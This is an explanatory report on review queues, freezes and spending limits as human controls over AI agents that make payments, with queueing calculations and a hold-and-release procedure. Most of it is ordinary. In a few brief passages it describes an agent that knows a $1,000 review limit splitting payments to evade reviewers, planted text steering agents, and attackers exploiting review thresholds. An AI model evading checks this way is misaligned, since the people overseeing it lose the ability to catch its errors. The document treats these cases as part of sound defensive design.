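# Review queues and freezes as human controls on payments made by AI agents

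## How AI agents move money and where people can step in

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal. Agents can now buy goods, pay invoices and place trades. According to CoinGecko's *Top Agent Cards for 2026*, Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe all launched payment cards for agents between 2025 and 2026. An agent's financial authority is the power that a person or firm gives it to commit money, subject to any limits attached.

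Two controls let people intervene once an agent has that authority. A review queue is a list of proposed transactions that do not execute until a person decides on each one. Sending a transaction to that queue instead of letting it run is called escalation. A freeze is an order that stops an agent, a credential, an account, an asset or a whole system from making further transactions until someone lifts it. People usually order a freeze after something has already gone wrong.

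Companies have long required a second signature on large cheques, and banks have long blocked stolen cards. Review queues and freezes apply the same ideas to payments made by AI agents. Agents act faster, though, and can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks at the account.

### What agents buy and pay for in 2026

Business purchasing is the most developed use. Mercury's *Agent cards*, a help page from a provider of business accounts and cards, lists vendor payments, flights, online advertising, developer tools and software subscriptions as typical purchases. The agent fetches the card number itself and can pay without a person at the checkout, up to a daily, weekly or monthly limit. Only a human can create such a card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and must do so in Mercury's app. Ramp's *Payments* explains that an agent using Ramp, which issues corporate cards,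 instead acts as the employee who connected it, with that employee's funds, spending limits, merchant rules and approvals. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Corpay and Sunrate also offer agent cards. It adds that 52% of finance chiefs would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

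Consumer products rely more on approval. On October 21, 2026, Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", to launch within a month. Customers register each AI assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account. They can then approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a cap such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Customers can delete a profile at any time, which works as a permanent freeze on that agent at Walmart. On the same day, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, an assistant that can make online purchases with the user's approval. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) adds that an automated classifier also vets the agent's actions. Amazon bars outside agents from its shop, and Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that several large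 American banks block unauthorised agents from moving customers' money.

Agents also pay for data and computing through protocols designed for machines. The best known, x402, lets a web service answer a request with a price, which the agent then pays in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) cites 136.7 million x402 settlements in 280 days on Base, a blockchain network, but notes that most of these are fictitious or internal to the operators. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects trading agents to have "bounded autonomy" in the near term, working as supervised assistants and as execution tools under tight constraints.

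### One payment from instruction to settlement

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay the week's supplier invoices, and one of them is a $400 bill for packaging.

A payment begins with the **instruction**, where the company also sets the agent's financial authority. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises providers to specify the transaction type, amounts, permitted merchants and timing, and to spell out how much discretion the agent has where the user has specified nothing. Some payment protocols record these terms in a digitally signed mandate. A person can stop a whole class of payments at once by narrowing the instruction, but has to foresee the problem.

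In the next step, the **proposal**, the agent reads the invoice and assembles a payee, an account number, an amount, a date and a reason. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the result as a structured payment intent with a stable identifier, so that every later step refers to the same obligation. Without the identifier, a retry after a network failure can look like a second bill. A review queue belongs at this step because no money has moved yet and a refusal causes only delay.

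**Authorisation** then happens twice. First, the company's own software checks the proposed payment against its policy. According to Highnote, a card-issuing platform, thresholds, vendor classifications and spending categories determine whether the payment clears automatically or goes to a human. The bank or card issuer then decides separately whether to honour the payment. A freeze on the card or account takes effect at this second check, where the issuer declines any payment that arrives. Zhang and colleagues see card networks' separate authorisation of every purchase as a weakness for agents that make many tiny payments, since each one carries the overhead. But it also helps someone who wants to stop an agent, because the issuer can refuse each purchase.

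Products differ in whether a person steps in before or after the agent gets a payment credential, which determines what a refusal can achieve. In Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, the agent files a spend request with an explanation, the customer gets a notification, and the wallet releases a one-time card or token only after the customer approves. If the customer refuses, the agent has nothing to pay with. Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* at the launch that every request needed this review, and that spending limits letting agents act alone were still to come. A Mercury agent already holds a working card number, so the company relies on spending limits and freezes. Ramp's single-use cards fall somewhere between the two. According to Ramp's *Agent cards*, the agent picks a fund and generates a card number that works at only one merchant and only up to the purchase amount. A mistaken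 purchase can still go through, but a thief who copies the number afterwards gains little.

In **clearing**, the payer's and payee's institutions exchange the payment details and work out what each owes the other. Some systems clear payments one by one within seconds, while others collect them into files and process the files at set times of day. A person may still be able to remove a payment from a file before the bank sends it. Freezing a card at this stage is generally too late, because purchases the issuer has already authorised normally still clear.

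**Settlement** is the transfer of money between the institutions. Settlement finality is the point after which the sender can no longer revoke the payment. The company can then still ask for the money back, dispute the charge or claim under a scheme rule. It can also carry out after-the-fact review, checking executed transactions to undo them or change the agent's limits. For the packaging bill, a reviewer might find that the agent paid the same invoice twice, in time to recover the second payment or at least prevent a third.

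### How long a payment stays reversible

The reversibility window is the time during which someone can still stop or undo a transaction at little cost. It ranges from months to almost nothing, and it often ends before or after settlement. A card purchase settles within days but can be disputed for much longer. A share trade binds both sides as soon as it executes, a day before the money and shares change hands.

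| Type of payment | Until when the payer can stop it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Until the issuer authorises it; the merchant can still cancel or refund | A dispute, commonly within about 120 days, on grounds that the card network lists |
| US batch transfer (ACH) | Until the sender's bank passes the file to the network's operator | A reversal within five banking days of settlement, for specified errors only |
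| Instant bank payment | Until the sender submits it | A request that the recipient may refuse |
| Stablecoin payment on a blockchain | Until the network includes it in a block, often within seconds | A voluntary refund; some issuers can freeze tokens |
| US share trade | Until the order executes | An opposite trade at the current price; in rare cases, cancellation by the exchange |

Card payments are the easiest to recover after fraud or when goods don't arrive, but payments an agent makes by mistake are harder to recover. Mercury preserves the customer's normal dispute rights on agent cards, but it holds the company responsible for how its agent uses them, as it would for an employee with a corporate card. Its stolen-card process is only for theft by an outsider. If the agent orders 400 boxes when the company needed 40, and an honest merchant delivers all 400, the company has poor grounds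 for a dispute and has to rely on the merchant's returns policy.

A company has a short time to stop a batch transfer through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most American payroll and many supplier payments, before the money moves. After that, it can try to reverse the transfer only under certain conditions. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, permits reversals for errors such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. A reversal is a new transaction in the opposite direction, and it can fail if the recipient has emptied the account. The permitted errors do not include a payment that the company meant to make to a supplier that turns out to be fraudulent.

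Instant payments leave almost no time for a person to step in. Transfers on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, reach the recipient within seconds, at any hour, and are final. European Union rules require instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds. A person who wants to prevent a bad instant payment has to do so before the agent submits it.

Agents can also pay in stablecoins. Zhang and colleagues consider a payment made directly on a blockchain complete when the network includes the transaction. Other designs let two parties exchange signed updates off the chain and settle the total later in a single transaction. The payer has less room to back out before settlement than the delay suggests, because the payee already holds a signed promise for each instalment. If tokens are stolen, the issuer can freeze them in the thief's wallet so that the thief can't spend them,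 but the freeze doesn't return them to the payer.

The cost of undoing a mistaken share trade depends on the market. American trades settle one business day after execution, but the buyer cannot withdraw during that day. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, normally only if a party asks within 30 minutes. This does not cover an agent that bought the wrong company's shares at a fair price, so the firm has to resell them and absorb any fall in price.

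The payment method a company chooses for its agent therefore partly determines its reversibility window. If the packaging supplier accepts both ACH and instant transfers and the bill is not due until Friday, paying by ACH gives a reviewer hours to check the payment at no extra cost. A company that switches its agent to instant payments for convenience loses those hours and has to do all its checking before the payment is sent.

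### A worked example and three measures

The following sections use one example with invented figures. A company's agent proposes 2,000 payments over a ten-hour day, averaging $400 each. Four of them are wrong, meaning that a person who knew all the facts would have refused them.

These figures imply a flow of $800,000 a day, or 200 payments and $80,000 an hour, with a payment every 18 seconds. One payment in 500 is wrong. If the wrong payments are of average size, they cost $1,600 a day, which is the most a review queue could save on an ordinary day. A freeze is meant for days when the agent breaks down or an attacker takes it over, and most of the payments are bad.

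Three measures describe how well either control works.

The *latency* of a queue is the time from proposal to decision. For a freeze, it is the time from the first fault to the last transaction that goes through, including the time it takes someone to notice the fault. At the example's normal pace, a freeze with a latency of 15 minutes lets through 50 payments, worth $20,000 in total.

*Coverage* is the share of harmful transactions that a control can reach. A queue that holds only payments above $1,000 does not cover a wrong payment of $300. Freezing one card does not stop an agent from sending bank transfers if it has access to them.

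A control's *reliability* is the share of harmful transactions it stops, out of those that reach it. Reviewers approve some harmful payments, and some freeze orders fail.

The share of all harmful transactions that a control stops is its coverage multiplied by its reliability. Suppose the company holds payments above $1,000 for review, and 3 of the day's 4 wrong payments are above that amount. Coverage is then 75%. If the reviewer catches 2 of those 3, reliability is 67% and the queue stops half of the wrong payments.

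Holding every payment raises coverage to 100%, but a lone reviewer who had two minutes for each of 300 payments then has 18 seconds for each of 2,000. If the reviewer rushes and catches only 1 of the 4 wrong payments, the queue stops half as many as before, despite full coverage. Spending two minutes on each payment might preserve reliability, but the work would take almost 67 hours, and latency would grow until suppliers went unpaid. Adding reviewers eases the conflict between coverage, reliability and latency, but it costs more.

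Freezes have a similar problem. A circuit breaker, a freeze or slowdown that triggers automatically when a measured limit is crossed, has low latency because it does not wait for a person to notice. But if it is set to trip at the slightest irregularity, it will also produce more false alarms, meaning harmless transactions that a control holds or freezes. In the example, one needless hour-long freeze delays 200 payments, nearly all of them good. Wider coverage can also slow a freeze, because an order that must reach every card, account and trading system takes full effect only when the slowest of them responds.

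Latency and reversibility are also linked, because a control can affect a payment only while the payment can still be stopped or reversed. A review at the end of each day may recover a duplicate ACH transfer, but even a careful review can do almost nothing about instant payments, which are already final by then.

Spending limits reduce how much latency matters, and Xiang and colleagues prove by how much for the system they designed, in which an agent may spend up to a fixed allowance in each window of time. If an attacker controls the agent's key from time *t*<sub>c</sub> until the owner's revocation takes effect at *t*<sub>r</sub>, the loss cannot exceed

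allowance × (⌈(*t*<sub>r</sub> − *t*<sub>c</sub>) / window length⌉ + 1),

or the money available in the account, if that is smaller. The brackets mean rounding up, and the extra 1 is there because an attack can straddle the boundary between two windows and use both allowances.

The agent in the example normally spends $80,000 an hour and has an allowance of $100,000 an hour. An attacker can spend much faster than the agent normally does, so if revocation takes 15 minutes, the bound on the loss is $200,000, ten times what the agent would normally spend in that time. An allowance of $4,000 a minute permits more spending over a full hour, $240,000, but limits the loss over those 15 minutes to $64,000. Shorter windows limit the loss from a fast attack more tightly, but they also block more legitimate bursts of payments, such as a batch of invoices all due at 9 a.m.

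## Choosing which payments wait for review and how many reviewers are needed

A company's choice of which payments to hold determines how much work its reviewers get. Lowering the review limit from $1,000 to $500 sends them more cases, and every case then waits longer. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which presents a design for building legal and company rules into an agent's software, concludes that a company can't set an escalation rule independently of staffing.

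### Rules for holding a payment

A limit on each payment is the simplest rule, but it doesn't limit the total. If reviewers see only payments above $1,000, the agent can make any number of $999 payments without review. At the worked example's pace of 200 payments an hour, almost $200,000 could leave the account in an hour. Even without an attacker, a faulty loop could pay the same $400 bill over and over without triggering a review. A cumulative limit on the total paid over a day, week or month closes this gap because small payments count towards it. The company still needs the per-payment limit, since otherwise one wrong payment could use up the whole day's allowance.

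Cumulative limits, though, block every payment after the budget runs out, including good ones. *APEX* (2026) tested daily spending limits on agents that pay for online services. The limits cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. A company can send payments over the limit to a person instead of refusing them, but its reviewers may then get a rush of cases late in the day.

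A list of approved payees restricts where the money can go. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed thousands of human-written attacks against a simulated payment agent. The agent made 140 transfers to payees off the list without an automatic check and none with the check, which Uchibeke's own company develops. Payments to approved payees still went through, so a list does little against a duplicate or inflated invoice from a real supplier.

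Another common rule holds the first payment to each payee. Once someone has checked the name and account number, later payments to the same account can go through without review. A change of bank details should count as a new payee, because a fraudster posing as a known supplier usually asks for payment to a different account. Companies can also hold payments that an agent proposes at night or at weekends, since an odd hour may indicate a fault and few people are around to notice one.

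The origin of an instruction can matter more than the amount. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a policy that allows an action, sends it for review or denies it, depending on its type, its value and where the instruction came from. The policy permits no irreversible action if the instruction came from something the agent read, such as a web page, because an attacker may have planted the text. An agent that pays invoices can't follow this rule strictly, since every invoice comes from outside the company. But it can check each invoice against the company's own purchase orders and escalate any that don't match.

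A risk score combines such signals into one number, and the company holds every payment that scores above a threshold. The company can raise the threshold until reviewers have a manageable number of cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, under which an agent escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is too low, if it is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. The book lists purchases as irreversible, so an agent that followed the rule literally would escalate all 2,000 daily payments in the example. A workable version has to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, for instance by setting a lower dollar limit for instant payments than for ACH transfers.

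AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers of oversight. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier suits ACH payments because an operator who reads the notice in time can still stop the payment before the bank sends its file.

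*Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, also denies outright any action that breaks the owner's basic policy or exceeds the budget. It asks the user only about actions that satisfy the basic policy but fall outside the current task. The user can approve one payment, or allow further payments to that vendor for the rest of the task to avoid answering the same question again.

### The eight checks in AESP

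Wang (2026), in *AESP*, applies most of these rules together. AESP, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, is open-source software that sits between an agent and its owner's cryptocurrency wallet. It tests each proposed payment against eight conditions, in this order:

1. The amount is within the limit for one payment.
2. The time is within permitted hours.
3. The recipient's address is on the approved list.
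4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of operation is on the approved list.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the owner wants to review the first one.
7. The payment leaves a minimum balance in the account.
8. The payment keeps the agent within its daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

A payment that passes all eight checks goes through; otherwise it goes to a review queue, unless another policy for the same agent permits it. Wang's reference policy allows up to 100 units per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Suppose an agent has spent 450 units in the past 24 hours and proposes at 8 p.m. to pay 80 units to an approved address. The payment passes the first seven checks but fails the eighth, because the daily total would reach 530.

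The daily and weekly budgets cover rolling periods, so an attacker can't spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. The software checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so two payments proposed at the same moment can't both pass against the same remaining budget. Wang acknowledges that a burst of payments can still spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds of the permitted hours beginning. Each currency has a separate budget, so an agent with 500 units a day in each of two stablecoins can spend 1,000.

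Two of AESP's choices would not suit every company. The sixth check tests whether the agent has paid anyone under the policy, not whether it has paid this payee, so a company that wants to look at every new supplier needs a separate record. Also, any one policy can permit a payment, so an "emergency" policy with a high limit and no payee list would let through payments that the everyday policy holds. AESP reduces this risk by requiring the owner to approve looser rules, with a confirmation for a new address and a fingerprint or face scan for a higher limit.

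Wang hypothesises that AESP will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments, block or escalate at most 5% of legitimate ones, and add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment. Wang has not yet reported results for these targets. Meeting the first two would be weak evidence of how often AESP would make mistakes at a real company, because about 950 of the 1,000 unauthorised requests in the planned test break one of the conditions by design, and the 500 legitimate ones satisfy them all.

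Real mistakes often satisfy every condition too. If the agent pays the $400 packaging bill twice, the second payment goes to an approved supplier, at a normal hour and within every limit. Only a comparison with past invoices would reveal the mistake, and software can make that comparison before any case reaches a person.

### How many of the held payments are wrong

The worked example's $1,000 limit holds 300 of the day's 2,000 payments, including 3 of the 4 wrong ones. One in 100 of the cases that reviewers see is therefore wrong, compared with one in 500 of all payments. In general:

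share of held payments that are wrong = coverage × share of all payments that are wrong ÷ share of payments held

Here that is 75% × 0.2% ÷ 15% = 1%. The rule makes errors five times as common in the queue as in the whole flow, but 297 of the 300 held payments are still false alarms. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If the agent made half as many mistakes of each kind, only one held payment in 200 would be wrong. Escalating everything dilutes the errors further. In a simulation where reviewers tire, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found that escalating everything let through a larger number of dangerous actions than a narrower rule did.

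The company can work out whether a review is worth its cost. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and a reviewer costs $40 an hour, so one review costs $3.33. Reviewing a payment pays for itself if the following product is larger than that:

chance that the payment is wrong × amount × share of the loss that the company could not recover later × reviewers' reliability

If reviews have the earlier reliability of two-thirds and the company could recover nothing, reviewing a held payment saves at least 1% × $1,000 × 2/3, or $6.67, on average, which is twice the cost of the review. Only one of the other 1,700 payments is wrong, and they average less than $300, so reviewing them would save roughly 12 cents each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise sets its thresholds by weighing harm against review cost.

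The same calculation gives different limits for different payments. If one in 50 first payments to a new payee is wrong, review is worth its cost for payments of $250 or more. If the company could later recover half of the loss, as it might with some card purchases, the limit rises to $500.

### How long a held payment waits

Reviewers need enough time for all the cases that arrive. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this throughput condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*: the number of items, multiplied by the review time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewer time available. Naito proposes it for patent offices, courts and journals that receive large volumes of AI-written submissions, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about such institutions. For a payment queue, the condition is closer to simple arithmetic. The example's 300 cases at five minutes each need 1,500 minutes a day. Three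 reviewers working ten hours each supply 1,800 minutes, which is enough, while two supply only 1,200. Reviewing all 2,000 payments would take 17 reviewers.

If the condition fails, some cases get no review or every case gets less time. At 400 cases a day, three reviewers could spend only four and a half minutes on each. Naito cites research on patent examiners who received fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

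Meeting the throughput condition doesn't guarantee a short wait, because cases arrive irregularly and reviewers who are idle at 10 a.m. can't use that time to handle a rush at 11. The standard model for estimating the wait is the M/M/c queue, which assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, that review times vary widely around their average, and that *c* reviewers take cases from a single line in order of arrival.

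The calculation uses the arrival rate *λ* (here 30 cases an hour), the rate *μ* at which one reviewer finishes cases (12 an hour) and the number of reviewers *c* (3). Dividing *λ* by *μ* gives the workload *a*, which is 2.5 reviewers' worth of work. Utilisation *ρ* is the share of the reviewers' available time that arriving cases take up. It equals *a* ÷ *c*, or 83%.

The Erlang C formula, which appears in textbooks such as *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), gives the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy:

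*P*<sub>wait</sub> = *B* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*<sup>*c*−1</sup>/(*c*−1)! + *B*), where *B* = *a*<sup>*c*</sup> ÷ (*c*! × (1 − *ρ*))

The terms before the final *B* represent the cases where at least one reviewer is free, and *B* represents the cases where none is. With the example's numbers, *B* is 15.625 and the other terms add up to 6.625, so *P*<sub>wait</sub> is 15.625 ÷ 22.25, or 70%.

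The mean wait is that probability divided by the team's spare capacity:

mean wait = *P*<sub>wait</sub> ÷ (*cμ* − *λ*)

Three reviewers can finish 36 cases an hour and 30 arrive, which leaves spare capacity for 6 more an hour. The mean wait before a review begins is 0.70 ÷ 6 hours, or about 7 minutes. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), which applies the same model to computer servers, also derives the chance of waiting longer than a given time *t* as *P*<sub>wait</sub> × e<sup>−(*cμ* − *λ*)*t*</sup>.

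| Reviewers | Cases an hour | Utilisation | Cases that have to wait | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 83% | 70% | 7 minutes | 26% |
| 4 | 30 | 63% | 32% | 1 minute | 2% |
| 3 | 35 | 97% | 95% | 57 minutes | 80% |

Adding a fourth reviewer cuts the wait from 7 minutes to about 1, because spare capacity triples from 6 cases an hour to 18. If the team stays at three reviewers and receives five more cases an hour, the wait rises to about 57 minutes, because spare capacity falls to one case an hour. The throughput condition still holds, with 1,750 minutes of work for 1,800 minutes of reviewer time. The 57 minutes is a long-run average. A team that starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter waits for most of the day, and would approach that average only if it carried its backlog over from one day to the next.

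Large teams can run closer to full capacity because a rush in one place coincides with a lull in another. In the textbook's figures, only 6.4% of arrivals wait when a team of 117 runs at 85% utilisation, compared with 70% when three reviewers run at 83%. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) uses a common rule of thumb that reflects this, in which the number of staff equals the workload plus a multiple of its square root. With a multiple of one, a workload of 2.5 requires about 4 reviewers, and a workload ten times as large requires 30 rather than 40. Several small companies would therefore need fewer reviewers in total if they shared one team.

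### Bursts, long cases and work that comes back

Payment queues are often less regular than the model assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study human review of AI output with more general formulas, in which uneven arrivals and uneven review times both lengthen the wait. As an approximation, the wait from the simpler model is multiplied by

(*c*<sub>a</sub>² + *c*<sub>s</sub>²) ÷ 2

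Here *c*<sub>a</sub>² measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and *c*<sub>s</sub>² how much review times vary. Each is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Both equal 1 in the M/M/c model, so the factor is 1. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as a single server, but the factor is also a rough guide for several reviewers.

If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the 7-minute wait would fall by half. Suppose instead that nine cases in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 32, because the reviewer has to phone a supplier. The average is still 5 minutes, but *c*<sub>s</sub>² is 3.24 and the wait rises to about 15 minutes. If arrivals are also bursty, with *c*<sub>a</sub>² at 4, the wait reaches about 25 minutes. A company that records only its average review time could not predict these longer waits.

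The delay from a predictable rush is easier to calculate directly. Suppose 60 of the day's 300 cases arrive together at 9 a.m., when the agent works through the invoices due that day, and the other 240 arrive evenly over the ten hours. Three reviewers finish 36 cases an hour while 24 new ones arrive, so they reduce the backlog by 12 an hour and clear it in five hours. Four reviewers would clear it in two and a half hours.

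Mistakes also create work. Bartolucci and Vivo count the time people spend correcting errors that got past review, which can overload a team that seemed to have enough staff. In the example, two wrong payments go out each day, one that the rule never held and one that a reviewer approved. If the same team spends three hours trying to recover each, its daily work rises from 25 hours of reviewing to 31 hours in total, more than the 30 hours that three reviewers have.

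### Whether the wait is short enough

Besanson compares the mean wait with the reversibility window. If the wait is longer, review is too slow to work as a control, however careful the reviewers are. Even a 57-minute wait is short enough for an ACH transfer that the bank will send in four hours, but any wait is too long for an instant payment that the agent has already submitted.

The test works differently if the agent holds the payment until someone decides. The money can't leave in the meantime, so a slow review delays the payment rather than letting it go out unchecked. Reviewers have until a supplier charges a late fee, a price quote expires or a customer gives up. In Besanson's own example, an agent that buys for a company must hold any order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds. If nobody has decided by then, the system refuses the order, which is called failing closed.

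A test that compares only the *mean* wait with the window is too lenient. The example's three reviewers pass Besanson's 600-second test because the mean wait is 7 minutes. But 26% of cases wait longer than 10 minutes, and the review itself takes another five on average. Under the M/M/c model, 46% of cases would have no decision within 10 minutes, or 19% with four reviewers. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because expired cases leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. If the system refuses every expired case, it refuses many good payments, since 99 in 100 held payments are fine. A company should therefore decide what share of cases may run out of time, perhaps 2%, and staff for that.

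### What to change when the wait is too long

If the company gets 35 cases an hour, has three reviewers and can't accept the 57-minute wait, it can narrow the rule, add staff, block some payments outright or slow the agent down.

| Change | Cases an hour | Reviewers | Mean wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 3 | 57 minutes | Late payments |
| Hold 10 fewer cases an hour | 25 | 3 | 2.6 minutes | More wrong payments go out unseen |
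| Add a reviewer | 35 | 4 | 2.2 minutes | Another salary |
| Refuse 10 cases an hour automatically | 25 | 3 | 2.6 minutes | The agent can't make some good payments |
| Slow the agent | 30 | 3 | 7 minutes | Payments wait before they reach the queue |

Narrowing the rule works best when the company can drop payments that are rarely wrong. In the original example, suppose the company holds payments above $1,000 only if the payee is new or the invoice doesn't match a purchase order. That might leave 60 cases a day, including 2 of the 4 wrong payments. One case in 30 is wrong, and a single reviewer can handle the queue with a mean wait of 5 minutes. Coverage falls from 75% to 50%. If the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong payments in this queue, the company stops 45% of all wrong payments, down from 50%, and needs a third of the staff it needed before.

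Adding a reviewer maintains coverage, but growth can use up the extra capacity. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year, hiring only postpones the point when the workload exceeds capacity. At 30% growth, the example's three reviewers would reach capacity after about eight months, and a fourth would delay that by another 13 months. Naito's argument concerns institutions that anyone can send work to. A company controls its own agent, so it can also limit how many cases the agent creates.

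Automatic refusal suits payments that are nearly always wrong, or that the agent can propose again in an acceptable form. It maintains coverage and takes no reviewer time, but it also blocks good payments that a reviewer could have approved. Slowing the agent does little harm when the problem is a morning rush and most bills aren't due for days. But if cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, slowing the agent only moves the backlog from the queue to the agent.

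Besanson suggests "tightening" the escalation rule, by which he means escalating earlier. This gives reviewers more time before the deadline but also sends them more cases, so it can make an overloaded queue worse. His more promising suggestion is to tell the agent the rules, so that it proposes fewer payments that break them. If this halved the 35 cases an hour, the mean wait would fall to about 43 seconds, a bigger improvement than adding a fourth reviewer would bring. Besanson treats this as a gain in efficiency, not safety. The checks have to stay in place because an agent that knows about a $1,000 limit might split a $1,500 payment in two, which would shorten the queue but hide the problem from reviewers.

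A company can also give its reviewers an AI assistant that reads the invoice first and suggests a decision. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, this relieves an overloaded queue only if the time to check the suggestion plus the expected time to correct missed errors is less than the time a person needs without help. Enough cases must also go through the assistant. If 40 cases arrive an hour and the assistant cuts the total time per case from five minutes to three, at least a quarter of the cases must go through it for three reviewers to keep up.

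Waits can get longer even when the average task takes less time. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI help cuts the average time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few missed errors come back as very long tasks. The wait gets longer unless people working without AI would have been busy more than 76% of the time.

### Thresholds that change with the backlog

A company that uses a risk score could raise the threshold for review when the queue is long. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives the best policy of this kind in a mathematical model. Each case sent to a person delays the cases behind it, so sending one causes more total delay when the backlog is longer. The best threshold rises with the backlog, and people see only the riskiest cases at busy times. The best threshold falls when the AI becomes less reliable, provided that the extra losses from its errors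 outweigh the extra congestion.

Wang and Rachev also prove that no threshold is enough if the cases that people must review for safety arrive faster, on average, than the reviewers can finish them. Either the queue grows without end or unsafe cases go through, so the company has to hire more reviewers or accept less work.

In their simulation, 10 cases a minute arrive and five reviewers can finish 6 between them, though the paper misstates this as 7.5.

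| Policy | Average total cost | Severe errors | Average cases with reviewers or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% | 0.22 |
| Threshold that responds to the backlog | 27.00 | 4.65% | 5.78 |
| Threshold that responds to the backlog and the AI's reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% | 6.14 |

Responding to the backlog produces almost all of the saving, while responding to reliability nearly halves the remaining severe errors. But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline because it left the five reviewers with an average of 0.22 cases between them, so they were idle most of the time while serious errors went through. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

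Bartolucci and Vivo's result is less reassuring. In their model, reviewers skip any case whose chance of error is below a threshold, and that threshold rises as reviewers' time becomes scarcer. When risky cases became more common in one of their examples, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore let more medium-risk cases through unchecked and spent less time on each high-risk one. Bartolucci and Vivo model high-risk cases becoming more frequent, whereas Wang and Rachev model mistakes becoming more harmful at the same score.

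In both models, a case that nobody reviews goes ahead. A payment system can instead delay or refuse an unreviewed payment, which is usually the better response to a long queue if the company can't reverse the payment. Otherwise an attacker could fill the queue with odd but harmless payments until the threshold rises, then send a harmful one.

Bartolucci and Vivo point out that attackers can learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it, and they suggest making some checks random. Each day, the company in the example could review a random 1% of the 1,700 payments it doesn't hold, or 17 payments. If one of those 1,700 were wrong each day, reviewers would find one about every 100 days, so the sample would mainly help against an attacker who sends many small payments. The 17 extra reviews would also raise the mean wait with three reviewers from 7 minutes to about 11.

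## Holding, approving and releasing a payment

Circumstances can change while a payment waits for review. The agent might revise the amount, the supplier might send new bank details, or another payment might empty the account. A well-built hold releases only the payment the reviewer approved, and only once.

### The six steps of a hold

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent in the worked example proposes to pay a supplier $1,800 by ACH for packaging film. The bill is due on Friday. The amount is above the company's $1,000 limit, so the payment goes to the review queue.

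1. **The agent proposes the payment.** It sends the payee, account number, amount, invoice number and due date to separate payment software. Only that software has the bank credential, so the agent can't pay the bill while the reviewer is still reading.
2. **The queue stores the proposal.** The record sits in a database that the agent can't edit, so a crash doesn't lose it and the agent can't alter it unnoticed. If the agent needs to correct something, it files a new proposal, which cancels the old one.
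3. **A person sees it.** The software builds the review screen from the stored record and current data. If it showed only the agent's own summary, a reviewer might approve a description that doesn't match the payment.
4. **The software records the decision.** The record names the reviewer, the time and the exact payment, so nobody can use the approval for a different one.
5. **The software checks the facts again.** Just before paying, it confirms that the invoice is still unpaid, that the bank details haven't changed and that the account has enough money. This catches prices and balances that went stale during the wait.
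6. **The payment runs once.** The software marks the approval as used and sends the payment with a unique identifier, which prevents double execution.

A proposal lapses if nobody decides on it by its deadline, so silence doesn't count as approval. An approval also lapses if the software doesn't use it in time, so an approval given on Wednesday can't release a payment a month later.

In the fifth step, the payee, account number, amount and invoice should match exactly, but the bank balance only has to be high enough, because it changes all day. The software should also reserve the money as it checks the balance, as AESP does with budgets. Otherwise, five held payments of $1,800 could each pass against the same $6,000 balance.

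### Tying an approval to one payment

Many systems collect approvals in one place and carry out actions in another. A log entry that says "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the payment Alice saw, and nothing forces the payment software to read the log. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a formal contract between the decision and the action. A small program called an adapter holds the only credential for the action and refuses to use it unless four conditions hold. Their main example is an agent's change to a software project, but the conditions carry over to payments:

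1. *The payment passed through the required approval.* If a finance manager must approve new payees, a clerk's approval doesn't release a payment to one. The adapter checks a record of the route that the payment took, and the AI model has no part in writing that record.
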